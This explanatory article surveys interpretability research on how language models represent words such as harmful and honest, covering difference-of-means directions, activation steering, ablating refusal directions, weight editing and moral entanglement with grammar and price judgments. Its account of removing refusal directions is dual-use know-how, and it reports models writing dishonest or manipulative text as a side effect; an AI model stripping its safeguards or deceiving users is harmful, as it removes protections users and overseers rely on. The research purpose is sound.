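# Editing what words such as safe, honest and harmful mean inside a language model, and the side effects

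## How a language model represents words such as safe, honest and harmful

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. It stores what it has learned about a word such as *harmful* as numbers rather than as a written definition, and anyone with access to those numbers can change them.

Suppose a hospital runs its own copy of a freely downloadable model to answer pharmacists' questions, and the model keeps declining questions about overdoses because it classes them as harmful. An engineer finds numbers inside the model that represent *harmful* and changes them, and the model then answers the pharmacists. But the same numbers may also help the model recognise insults or refuse to help someone carry out a poisoning, so the engineer has to check what else the edit changed.

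*Safe*, *honest*, *harmful* and *good* are value-laden words, meaning that they evaluate as well as describe. A language model does not represent such a word in a single location, and the effect of an edit depends on where the editor makes it.

### From the word to the prediction

A small program called the tokeniser first splits a text such as "Lilies are harmful to cats" into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Common evaluative words often stay whole. For example, *good*, *bad*, *right* and *wrong* are single tokens in all 14 of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. A rarer word may be split into two or three pieces, in which case the model has no single entry for it.

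For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding, in a table with one row per token (*Curved Inference*, 2025). In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers of computation (*Rule vs. Consequence*, 2026). The word *harmful* starts with the same vector in a sentence about lilies as in a court ruling. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of its Claude models, describes the vector at the first layer as encoding "little more than the identity of the current token".

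The layers then add to it. Each layer makes two additions, one from an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this as

h(layer n) = h(layer n − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

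where h is the list of numbers at one position. These running values are the model's activations. In "Lilies are not harmful to dogs", attention can carry the *not* forward to the position of *harmful*, so that after some layers the vector there stands for more than the bare word.

A model can also represent harm when nobody has used the word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a user who mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently without knowing the danger. Activation patterns that correspond to the words *dangerous* and *WARNING* appeared in Claude while it was still processing the user's message. Before the model was trained as an assistant, these patterns appeared only once it began to write a reply. If the user never typed the word *dangerous*, the stored vector that the model looks up when it processes that word plays no part.

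After the last layer the model turns the activations at the final position into a prediction. It uses a second table, which holds an output word vector for every token, and takes the dot product of each output vector with the activations (multiply matching entries, then add up). The dot products are scores, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(next token) = softmax(W · norm(h))

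Here W is the output table, h is the activation vector after the last layer and norm is a rescaling step. After "Lilies are", the token *harmful* gets a high probability if h points in a similar direction to the output vector of *harmful*. Lombardo and colleagues traced this process in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models form a set of candidate tokens over roughly the first fifth of their layers, narrow it down over the next three fifths, and convert the chosen token into a form that the output table can match in the last fifth.

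Some models use one table for both input and output. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters use one table, while those with 8 billion or more use two. In a shared table, changing the row for *harmful* changes both how the model represents the word as input and how likely it is to predict it. Lopardo and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared table and one with separate tables, and found that training had shaped the shared table mostly for prediction. It resembled the separate output table (average similarity 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match) more than the separate input table (0.53).

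Both tables and the matrices inside the attention and feed-forward steps are part of the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in the model's file. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the model computes new activations for each text and doesn't keep them afterwards. A change to the weights therefore affects every later use until someone reverses it, while a change to the activations has to be repeated each time the model runs.

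### Finding a direction for harm

Of the 4,096 numbers at a given position, usually no single one means harm. Researchers look instead for a direction: a vector in the space of activations along which a concept appears to vary. The most common recipe is the difference of means. One collects texts about harmful things and comparable texts about harmless things, runs both sets through the model, and records the activations at the same layer and position, often the last token. Then one averages each set and subtracts:

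v(raw) = average over harmful texts − average over harmless texts

Dividing the result by its own length gives a unit vector v, of length 1.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the harmful texts average (4, 5) and the harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product h·v is then a harm score for any text. The average harmful text scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the average harmless text scores 1.4.

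Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, applied this recipe to 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used short scenarios about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five concerns of a theory in moral psychology. For each concern, they computed a direction at every layer by contrasting its scenarios with those for the other concerns or with breaches of social convention. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same subtraction to requests that a model should refuse and benign requests. This gives a refusal direction, which may differ from the direction that tracks whether the model judges a request harmful.

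Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, computed a direction from only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", by subtracting the activations of one from those of the other. *Rule vs. Consequence* trains a simple classifier to separate two sets of activations and uses the classifier's weights as the direction.

None of these methods can separate the intended concept from anything else that differs between the two sets. If the harmful texts are longer or angrier, the direction will partly track length or anger. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only one to three tokens, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground".

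They also show that a direction's label can be badly misleading. They used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations down into a few components) to find 91 directions in Llama-3.2-1B that looked moral. The average response was 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. But the moral prompts all ended in *morally* and the neutral ones in words such as *typically*. When the researchers swapped the endings, the response to the moral prompts fell to 0.007 and the response to the neutral prompts rose to 0.096. The directions mostly tracked the word *morally*, which shows why a name such as "harmfulness direction" should be treated as a hypothesis about a vector and tested.

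### Adding a direction and removing it

Given a unit vector v, there are two basic ways to change an activation vector h. Addition pushes h along the direction by a chosen amount a:

h' = h + a·v

Directional ablation removes whatever part of h lies along the direction:

h' = h − (h·v)v

With v = (0.6, 0.8) again, a text with activations h = (3, 1) has a score of h·v = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Addition with a = 2 gives (3, 1) + (1.2, 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6), which raises the score to 4.6. Ablation gives (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), which reduces the score to 0.

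Addition shifts every text by the same amount, so it preserves the gap between the harmful and harmless averages. With a = −5, the average harmful text moves from (4, 5) to (1, 1), where the average harmless text was, but the average harmless text also moves, to (−2, −3). Ablation instead sets every text's score to 0. This moves both averages to the same point, (0.16, −0.12), so later layers can no longer separate them by this direction. Because an average harmless text scored 1.4 before ablation, a score of 0 doesn't make every text look harmless; it only removes the distinction between harmful and harmless texts along this direction.

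The same arithmetic shows why an edit aimed at one concept can change another. Suppose the model encodes dishonesty along u = (1, 0), so the text with h = (3, 1) has a dishonesty score of 3. The addition raises that score from 3 to 4.2, and the ablation lowers it from 3 to 1.44. Only a direction at right angles to v keeps its score. Researchers would have to measure whether the directions for harm and dishonesty are at right angles in a real model.

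The editor also has to choose a layer and a strength. Turner and colleagues took the difference between two prompts, without scaling it to length 1, multiplied it by a coefficient with an absolute value typically between 3 and 15, and added the result at the chosen layer. They chose both settings by search and found that the middle layers worked best. When they added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, GPT-2-XL completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

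### The moral direction in BERT

Work on directions for right and wrong began with BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) adapted a method from research on gender bias, which had found a direction in word vectors that separates male from female terms. They put verbs such as *smile*, *help*, *steal* and *murder* into question templates ("Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?") and averaged the sentence vectors for each verb. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these averages varied most. Although they gave the procedure no moral labels, *kill*, *murder* and *slaughter* fell at one end of this direction and *congratulate*, *welcome* and *smile* at the other.

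The follow-up, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), compared the scores with human opinion. It computed the direction from 54 verbs and put the same moral questions to 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 people online. The scores correlated with the two groups' answers at 0.78 and 0.79. They also depended at least partly on context. On a scale from −1 to 1, killing people scored −1.0 and killing time 0.4. But eating meat scored −0.6, while the Darmstadt group averaged 0.0 and the online group 0.8. The 2019 version had also rated travelling to Germany as a don't, alongside travelling to North Korea, and the researchers suspected that historical material in Wikipedia was the cause.

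The direction tracked a good deal of ordinary moral opinion in text, but it was less of a natural axis of BERT than the phrase "moral direction" suggests. It accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the chosen verbs, which came from earlier lists of approved and disapproved actions. When the researchers drew verbs at random, the figure fell to about 15%, and the correlation with human answers was moderate at best and sometimes absent. The original result therefore depended partly on the choice of verbs.

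The method also depended on a version of BERT with extra training for comparing sentences. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) tried it without that training, by averaging token vectors. For English, the correlation with human answers was −0.13 in one BERT model and 0.65 in a multilingual one, compared with 0.79 to 0.86 in models trained to compare sentences. They also found that the scores depended heavily on individual words and often didn't reflect negation properly, which is a problem for a measure that should separate "harmful" from "not harmful".

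The larger gap for editing is that Schramowski and colleagues used the direction only to compute scores and did not change BERT itself. When they used the scores to filter the words that another model, OpenAI's GPT-2, could choose next, the share of prompts that led to at least one highly toxic continuation fell from 9.82% to 1.17%. This result shows that the score is useful, but not whether BERT's own predictions depended on the direction, which only an intervention such as addition or ablation can test.

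### Three places to intervene, and who can reach them

An editor can change a word's vector, or the activations or weights in the layers between the input and output tables. Changing a word's vector means overwriting a row in one of the tables, so the editor needs the model's file and the means to run the altered version. A new input vector for *harmful* affects only texts that contain that token, and a new output vector directly alters only the score for predicting it. The vectors for *dangerous* and *unsafe* stay the same because those words have their own rows.

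Steering the activations does not change the model's file. It requires software that can read and overwrite the model's intermediate values as it runs, and the original behaviour returns when the software stops. Anthropic gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and replaced the internal pattern for *spider* with the one for *ant*, which changed the answer from 8 to 6. Anthropic can do this because it holds Claude's weights, which it does not publish. For outsiders, it arranged a demonstration on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. In 2021, Schramowski and colleagues could ask GPT-3 moral questions but could not extract a direction from it, because OpenAI offered it only as a service that takes in text and returns text.

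Weight editing usually targets the feed-forward steps. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a widely held view that these steps act as a store of keys and values, in which one matrix responds to a pattern in the activations and a second returns a vector to add. To redefine *harmful*, an editor changes the vector returned for the patterns associated with the word. This requires write access to the model file and some computation to work out the change. Every copy of the edited file then includes the change, and users need no special tools for it to take effect.

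The hospital's engineer can use all three, because the engineer has the file and runs it on the hospital's own machines. A member of the public with only a chat window can at most redefine a word in the prompt.

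## When an edit changes a meaning and when it only changes an answer

After an engineer edits a hospital's model, it answers pharmacists' questions about overdoses. The model may no longer classify those questions as harmful, or it may still do so but no longer decline to answer them. The difference matters if the hospital also uses the model's classification of harm for something else, such as flagging messages for review.

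### Four tests

A person who knows what *harmful* means can define it, recognise cases of it, draw conclusions from it and act on it. An editor can test a model in the same four ways. Suppose the engineer wants a request to count as harmful only if answering it is likely to lead to an injury, so that a pharmacist's question about toxic doses no longer counts. The engineer edits the weights and tries four prompts, with these (invented) results:

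| Test | Prompt | Answer the new meaning requires | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | What makes a request harmful? | Answering it is likely to lead to an injury | Answering it is likely to lead to an injury |
| Cases | A pharmacist treating a patient asks what dose of paracetamol damages the liver. Is the request harmful? | No | Yes |
| Conclusions | Request 212 is harmful. Is answering it likely to lead to an injury? | Yes | Not necessarily |
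| Action | What dose of paracetamol damages the liver? | The model answers | The model declines |

The model produces the new definition but uses the word as it did before. If an edit only suppressed refusals, the model would instead answer the pharmacist but still call the request harmful and define the word in the old way. If the hospital checked only whether pharmacists got their answers, it would mistake that edit for a change of meaning.

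A correct definition is also weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions reveal the mistake. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to modify one, and they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, where random guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o explained an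 ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write one, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

None of the 32 concepts was a value-laden word, and newer models may do better, but these models' definitions and classifications disagreed without any editing. An editor therefore has to compare the same cases before and after the edit. A measure called instance change does this for definitions rewritten in the weights.

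### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The cases test and the action test can also give different results inside a model. A chat model receives the user's instruction followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that models refused harmful instructions much less often without these closing tokens. This suggested that the refusal sometimes forms at the closing tokens, after the model has processed the whole instruction.

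Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so you can't tell from ordinary cases whether the activations track harmfulness or refusal. According to the project's website, they used ordinary cases only to form two reference clusters, one of refused harmful requests and one of accepted harmless ones. They then looked at the exceptions, harmful requests that were accepted and harmless ones that were refused.

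At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped requests by harm. Harmful requests that the model had accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused lay closer to the harmless cluster. At the last token of the prompt, the activations grouped requests by the model's response instead, with accepted harmful requests near other accepted requests and refused harmless requests near other refused ones. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of exception by harm in every model.

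According to a counterargument in their forum post, the activations at the end of the prompt might also represent harm, but wrongly. The model would then accept a harmful request because it had misjudged the request as harmless by that point. The clusters can't rule this out, since both explanations predict the same ones.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, each as a difference of means. In Llama 2, they report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet adding either one to the activations of a harmless request made the model refuse it, so an editor who looked only at refusals could not have told the two directions apart.

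### The reply inversion task

To separate them, Zhao and colleagues needed a question on which judging a request harmful and refusing it would lead to different words. They put each request into a prompt that ends by asking, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In this task "Certainly", which usually opens a helpful reply, marks a request as harmful, while "No", which usually goes with a refusal, marks it as harmless. (One sentence in the forum post has the two answers the wrong way round.)

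When a user wants to make a cake, the unsteered model answers "No", and adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly". If this direction were just another way to trigger refusals, adding it should have pushed the model further towards "No". When a user wants to make a bomb, the unsteered model answers "Certainly", and subtracting the direction changes the answer to "No".

Adding the refusal direction mostly leaves the cake answer at "No". This is weak evidence that the model's judgment is intact, because "No" is both the correct answer and the word that a push towards refusal would produce. In the more informative bomb example, Zhao and colleagues show that adding the refusal direction changes "Certainly" to "No", so the model labels making a bomb as harmless. A direction that represented harm would have kept the answer at "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to favour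 negative words whatever they mean, so this edit changes the model's answer about harm without any sign that it changes the model's judgment.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter called jamies objected to the word *refusal* here. The "refusal rate" in the study's graph for this task is how often the model answers "No", but a model that truly refused would decline to answer the question. The commenter argued that if steering along the refusal direction mostly produces "No", it has failed to produce a refusal, which perhaps undermines the claim that the direction controls refusal at all. The commenter accepted that the contrast between the two directions still stands.

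Zhao confirmed that the rate was the share of "No" answers, because the prompt allows only two replies, "No" and "Certainly". Zhao wrote that the direction is named for its usual effect, which is to make the model produce words that carry a sense of refusal, and that the context determines which words those are. Without the restriction to two replies, Zhao expected some replies to decline and others to say something like "No". It remained open whether models represent the idea of declining separately from the words they use to decline.

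Elsewhere, the study counts refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry", which also measures wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the wording of a model's refusals without changing its decision to refuse. The experiment used Gemma-2-9B and prompts that ask the model to disclose its hidden instructions, which it already refuses to do. Adding a direction associated with refusals of harmful content made the model phrase these refusals like refusals of harmful content. Random vectors of the same size served as controls.

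### How far the separation holds

Several later results support the idea that harm detection and refusal are separate processes in a model. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of harm, so they propose using that representation as a safeguard. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, could separate harmful from harmless requests in the activations of 12 small models, including versions modified to stop refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model shared harm detection across languages, even though its refusals varied between them. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer (cosine at most 0.10).

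The causal evidence is more limited. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the reply inversion test on newer models. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter test on Llama, which used steering vectors of matched size and a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". The causal claim in this replication therefore rests on Qwen2.5-14B alone.

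The same paper describes an edit that changed a model's actions but hardly affected its moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction at one layer of OLMo-3-7B and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Unexpectedly, the model refused 33 requests it had answered before the edit, while it answered 17 it had refused. Its accuracy on 120 moral judgment questions hardly changed, from 74.2% to 75.0%. Removing a direction for moral judgment made the model refuse 12 more requests and answer none that it had refused before, so its judgments and refusals may not be fully independent.

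Removing refusal from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%, so refusal and moral judgment were clearly not separate in that model. *HARC* (2026) reports that the model's harmfulness and refusal directions are closely coupled in the middle layers and most separate in the late ones. Turner and colleagues found steering most effective in the middle layers, so an editor who follows their advice may change judgment and refusal together. The measured overlap can also depend on which token the directions are taken from. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the instruction and the refusal direction at a later token, but 0.98 when both came from the instruction's last token, where the two sets of example requests overlapped.

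### What a word does when used as an instruction

People use value-laden words to tell a model how to write, as well as asking it to define them or apply them to cases. The action test then examines how the model adjusts its output when the word is in the prompt. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) calls this effect the word's operational semantics. A model could define *enthusiastic* correctly and still write dishonestly whenever a user asks for enthusiasm.

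Their method compares two thesauruses, one derived from the model and one from people. For the model's thesaurus, they first ask it to "write an enthusiastic article about cats" and keep the result. Next they take the plain prompt, "write an article about cats", and calculate how the vector of the first user token would have to change to make the enthusiastic article more probable:

e(w) = gradient of log p(output written with word w | plain prompt)

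The gradient with respect to that token's vector, averaged over 100 prompts, gives one vector per word. If two words have vectors that point the same way, they change the model's output in similar ways. For Llama 3 8B, a pair of words counted as similar if the cosine between their vectors was at least 0.98 and as dissimilar if it was below −0.5. For Mistral 7B, the limits were 0.93 and −0.1.

For the human thesaurus, ten annotators judged pairs of qualities by whether asking for one should also produce the other. They labelled only the 1,260 pairs that the model's thesaurus had marked as similar or dissimilar, because labelling all 27,084 possible pairs would have cost too much. Three annotators judged each pair, and a judgment counted only if all three agreed.

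The researchers then looked for pairs of words where the model's thesaurus didn't match people's expectations. If two words have similar effects in the model but people don't expect one to bring the other, the pair may produce an unexpected side effect. If people expect the words to go together but the thesaurus lists them as dissimilar, the pair may produce what Jones and colleagues call an inadequate update. For example, asking for a "thorough" text might not make it more detailed.

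A clash is only a prediction about what the model will write, so the researchers tested it last. For a sample of up to 30 pairs of each kind, the model wrote 100 texts with the word and 100 without, and GPT-4 judged which text in each comparison had more of the second quality. In Llama 3 8B, the predicted side effects appeared in 79.7% of comparisons. For pairs that people had called unexpected, chosen without the model's thesaurus, the figure was 48.1%. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 66.5% and 36.6%. Inadequate updates were rarer, at 28.0% for Llama and 29.8% for Mistral.

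When Llama 3 8B was asked for an "enthusiastic" text, the result was more dishonest 97% of the time. In one example, the plain article about the James Webb Space Telescope described its findings in general terms, while the enthusiastic version claimed that the telescope had detected water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, a possible sign of life. Requests for "playful" texts produced more harmful ones 95% of the time. When Mistral edited its own answers to promote the "value of freedom", a phrase from the written principles that Anthropic used to train Claude, the answers became more manipulative 85% of the time. Anthropic's training method includes this kind of editing, so a side effect of it could end up in the trained model.

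These percentages count comparisons, so an enthusiastic article could count toward the 97% because of an exaggeration that the plain article lacked, even if it contained no outright lie. The 48.1% for pairs chosen without the model's thesaurus is also high, which suggests either that side effects are common or that GPT-4 finds them easily. However, GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators 97% of the time in cases where all three of them agreed. Both models are also small and more than two years old. Still, the study shows that a value-laden word can have side effects before anyone edits its meaning. An engineer who edits *harmful* and then finds that the model's texts have become less honest needs to know how honest the original model's texts were when the same word appeared in its prompts.

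### Is a direction the concept it is named after?

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still doubt that anyone has edited the model's concept of harm. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers name a direction after the texts they used to find it, or after the change in output when they add it.
2. Those texts can differ in other respects, and quite different vectors can produce the same change in output.
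3. A direction can therefore separate harmful from harmless texts, or change a model's answers, without being what the model uses to represent harm.
4. An edit changes the meaning of *harmful* only if it changes what the model uses to represent harm.
5. So a change in answers after steering along a "harmfulness direction" does not show that the meaning has changed.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) states the second premise mathematically. For small changes, adding a·v to the activations changes the output scores by approximately a·J·v, where the matrix J describes how strongly each score responds to each activation. If a vector z has no effect on the scores (J·z = 0), then v + z has the same effect as v. Suppose the later layers respond to only the first two of three activation values. Then adding (0.6, 0.8, 0) produces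 the same output as adding (0.6, 0.8, 5), although the cosine between the two vectors is only about 0.2.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with vectors for five traits, including truthfulness and politeness. Adding random components at right angles to a vector made a negligible difference to its effect, on average 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Vectors from two different extraction methods also had similar effects, though the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This comparison supports the sceptic only if both vectors changed the trait substantially, because two vectors that did almost nothing would also have similar effects. The mathematics, too, shows only that a vector can contain a component with no effect. The vectors v and v + z share the component that produces the effect, and that component might still be the concept.

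Other findings bear more directly on the third premise. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that identify a concept well in texts but suppress it when added and bring it out when subtracted. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a milder mismatch for mathematical concepts in two reasoning models. The researchers steered each model along a concept's vector, had the unsteered model process the resulting text, and measured its activations along the same vector. The measurement moved as intended for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 in the smaller. But the concept's name appeared at most once per 10,000 words in the smaller model's texts, with or without steering.

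One can reply to the sceptic by rejecting the fourth premise. If the definitions, classifications, conclusions and actions all change together, and keep doing so in new situations, then the meaning has changed in every sense that matters to a user, whichever vector the model "really" uses. The sceptic can answer that no one can test every situation, and that predicting what happens in the untested ones requires knowing the mechanism, though both sides would want much the same experiments.

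The most useful tests are those in which the named concept and its closest rival predict opposite results, as in the reply inversion task. They need a control that uses random vectors of the same size, which is the check the Llama result failed. The effect should also persist when the prompt format changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that vectors chosen for their strong effect on answers were often less effective when extracted from French or multiple-choice prompts instead of open-ended English ones. The direction should also introduce the same concept whatever the prompt. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) measures this by having another language model name the main concept that steering added to each reply, then checking how similar the names are.

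The reply inversion task tests only whether a model counts a request as harmful, so the conclusions test would add a check on what the model infers from that judgment. If adding the harmfulness direction makes a model represent baking a cake as harmful, the model should also conclude, in French as well as in English, that schools shouldn't teach baking. If it answers "Certainly" to the question about harm but still recommends the baking class, the edit has probably changed only the answer.

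## How moral words are tied to other judgments inside a model

If an edit makes a model represent baking a cake as harmful, the model should also call baking dangerous, because that follows from what *harmful* means. But it shouldn't start judging cake recipes ungrammatical. If it does, the model has an entanglement, meaning that its judgment of grammar depends on its representation of harm although people keep the two apart.

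One way to tell an entanglement from a legitimate connection is to compare the model with people. Human ratings of how harmful and how dangerous things are rise and fall together, so a model's should too. Human ratings of morality and grammar don't, because a grammatical sentence can describe an immoral act, as in "I stole medication from an elderly patient in my care." Suppose the hospital's model also grades how well staff write their incident reports. If its judgment of grammar is entangled with harm, it will give a clear report of that theft a low mark, and an engineer who edits *harmful* may also change the marks.

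### How far a shift along one direction moves another

When two directions aren't at right angles, a shift along one also moves the reading on the other, and the angle between them gives a first estimate of how far. Let v be a unit vector for moral goodness and u a unit vector for grammatical correctness. If an editor adds a·v to the activations h, the reading on u becomes

(h + a·v)·u = h·u + a(v·u)

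where v·u is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. With a cosine of 0.6, a shift of 2 along the moral direction raises the grammar reading by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, just as the dishonesty score rose by 1.2 in the earlier example. With a cosine of −0.6, the reading falls by 1.2.

An overlap of this size is realistic. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) measured the overlap between morality and grammar in an OpenAI embedding model, which converts a whole text into a single vector. They built a moral direction by subtracting phrases such as "ethically depraved" from phrases such as "morally virtuous", and built a grammar direction in the same way. The two directions correlated at 0.58, while a control attribute, physical movement, correlated with each at only 0.04.

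The calculation is only a first approximation because it describes only the layer where the editor adds the vector. Later layers can amplify the change, reverse it or be unaffected by it. Cho and colleagues scored 68 sentences along a moral direction and a price direction in Qwen2.5-7B. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.37 at layer 9 and at −0.80 at layer 17, so measurements at these two layers would lead an editor to expect opposite side effects.

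The researchers' examples can also create an overlap between directions for, say, security and banking, just as some supposedly moral directions mostly tracked the word *morally*. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write texts that did and didn't express the value of security. Words such as *digital* and *financial* were frequent in the first set and rare in the second. Of the 25 most frequent words in each set, 22 were not among the other set's top 25. That number fell to 8 when the researchers had GPT-4o turn each text into its opposite while keeping the setting the same.

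For their experiments on chat models, Cho and colleagues computed the moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad deeds that they did not match in this way. The direction correlated with human ratings of 464 other moral scenarios, but not with the sizes of animals, the temperatures of US states or the wetness of weather. It could still partly track science fiction, because the good deeds include hiding a child from soldiers and the bad ones include releasing a swarm of nanobots.

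### Grammar and prices in immoral sentences

Overlapping directions matter to users only if they affect the model's answers. To test the answers, Cho and colleagues began with 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. They wrote four versions of each, ranging from no grammatical errors to at least four, so that morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. A second set of 68 placed the same actions near an irrelevant object from one of four price levels. For instance, while the narrator donates a kidney, the nurse wears a $25 Casio watch in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

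Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the first set on a scale from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. The average moral and grammar ratings correlated at 0.05, so people distinguished the two qualities. For the second set, the correct answers were retail prices, which also correlated with the moral ratings at 0.05. The models then rated the sentences for one quality at a time.

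Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, while people rated it at 8.22. The model gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement money on clean water for villages in a drought, even though the sentence, as the paper quotes it, contains a mistake (*saving* for *savings*). The table shows how strongly ten models' ratings correlated with morality and with the correct answers.

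| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and retail prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
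| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

In the price task, OLMo 3.1 32B in effect rated how moral the act was and ignored the object. Every model's moral ratings, however, agreed with people's at 0.91 or better and hardly responded to errors or prices. The influence therefore runs in one direction, from morality to the other two judgments. Cho and colleagues suggest that training may emphasise moral judgment more, but they are not certain of the cause. If the asymmetry carries over to edits, changing *harmful* is more likely to affect a model's price estimates than changing *expensive* is to affect its moral ratings.

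The large closed models show almost no entanglement in their answers, though GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, still shows it for prices. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, also shows almost none, so access to the weights doesn't seem to explain the difference. The number of parameters didn't predict the effect either (correlations of 0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for prices). Models from the same family tended to show similar results, which suggests that the effect depends on how developers train them.

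Cho and colleagues suspect that the closed models may still have entangled representations and override them before answering. Their evidence comes from OpenAI's embedding model, where the sentences' grammar scores correlated at 0.68 with human moral ratings but at only 0.14 with human grammar ratings. The embedding model is a weak proxy for the chat models, because it entangled morality with grammar and not with price, while GPT-5.4 nano did the reverse.

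The same correlations could arise if immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both rare in the training data and the model gives lower ratings to any improbable sentence. But moral and grammar ratings in Qwen2.5-7B still correlated at 0.49 after the researchers statistically removed the effect of each sentence's improbability.

Good deeds are also more pleasant to read about, so the researchers tested the effect of pleasantness separately, using morally neutral scenes that ranged from a hot bath to a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. Pleasantness had little effect on grammar ratings, reaching significance in only one of 11 models. It correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of 19 models, and in Qwen2.5-7B its correlation (0.85) was stronger than morality's (0.73). A further test on that model made pleasantness and morality vary more independently. Morality still correlated with price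 at 0.46 after the researchers adjusted for pleasantness, so both probably affect price ratings.

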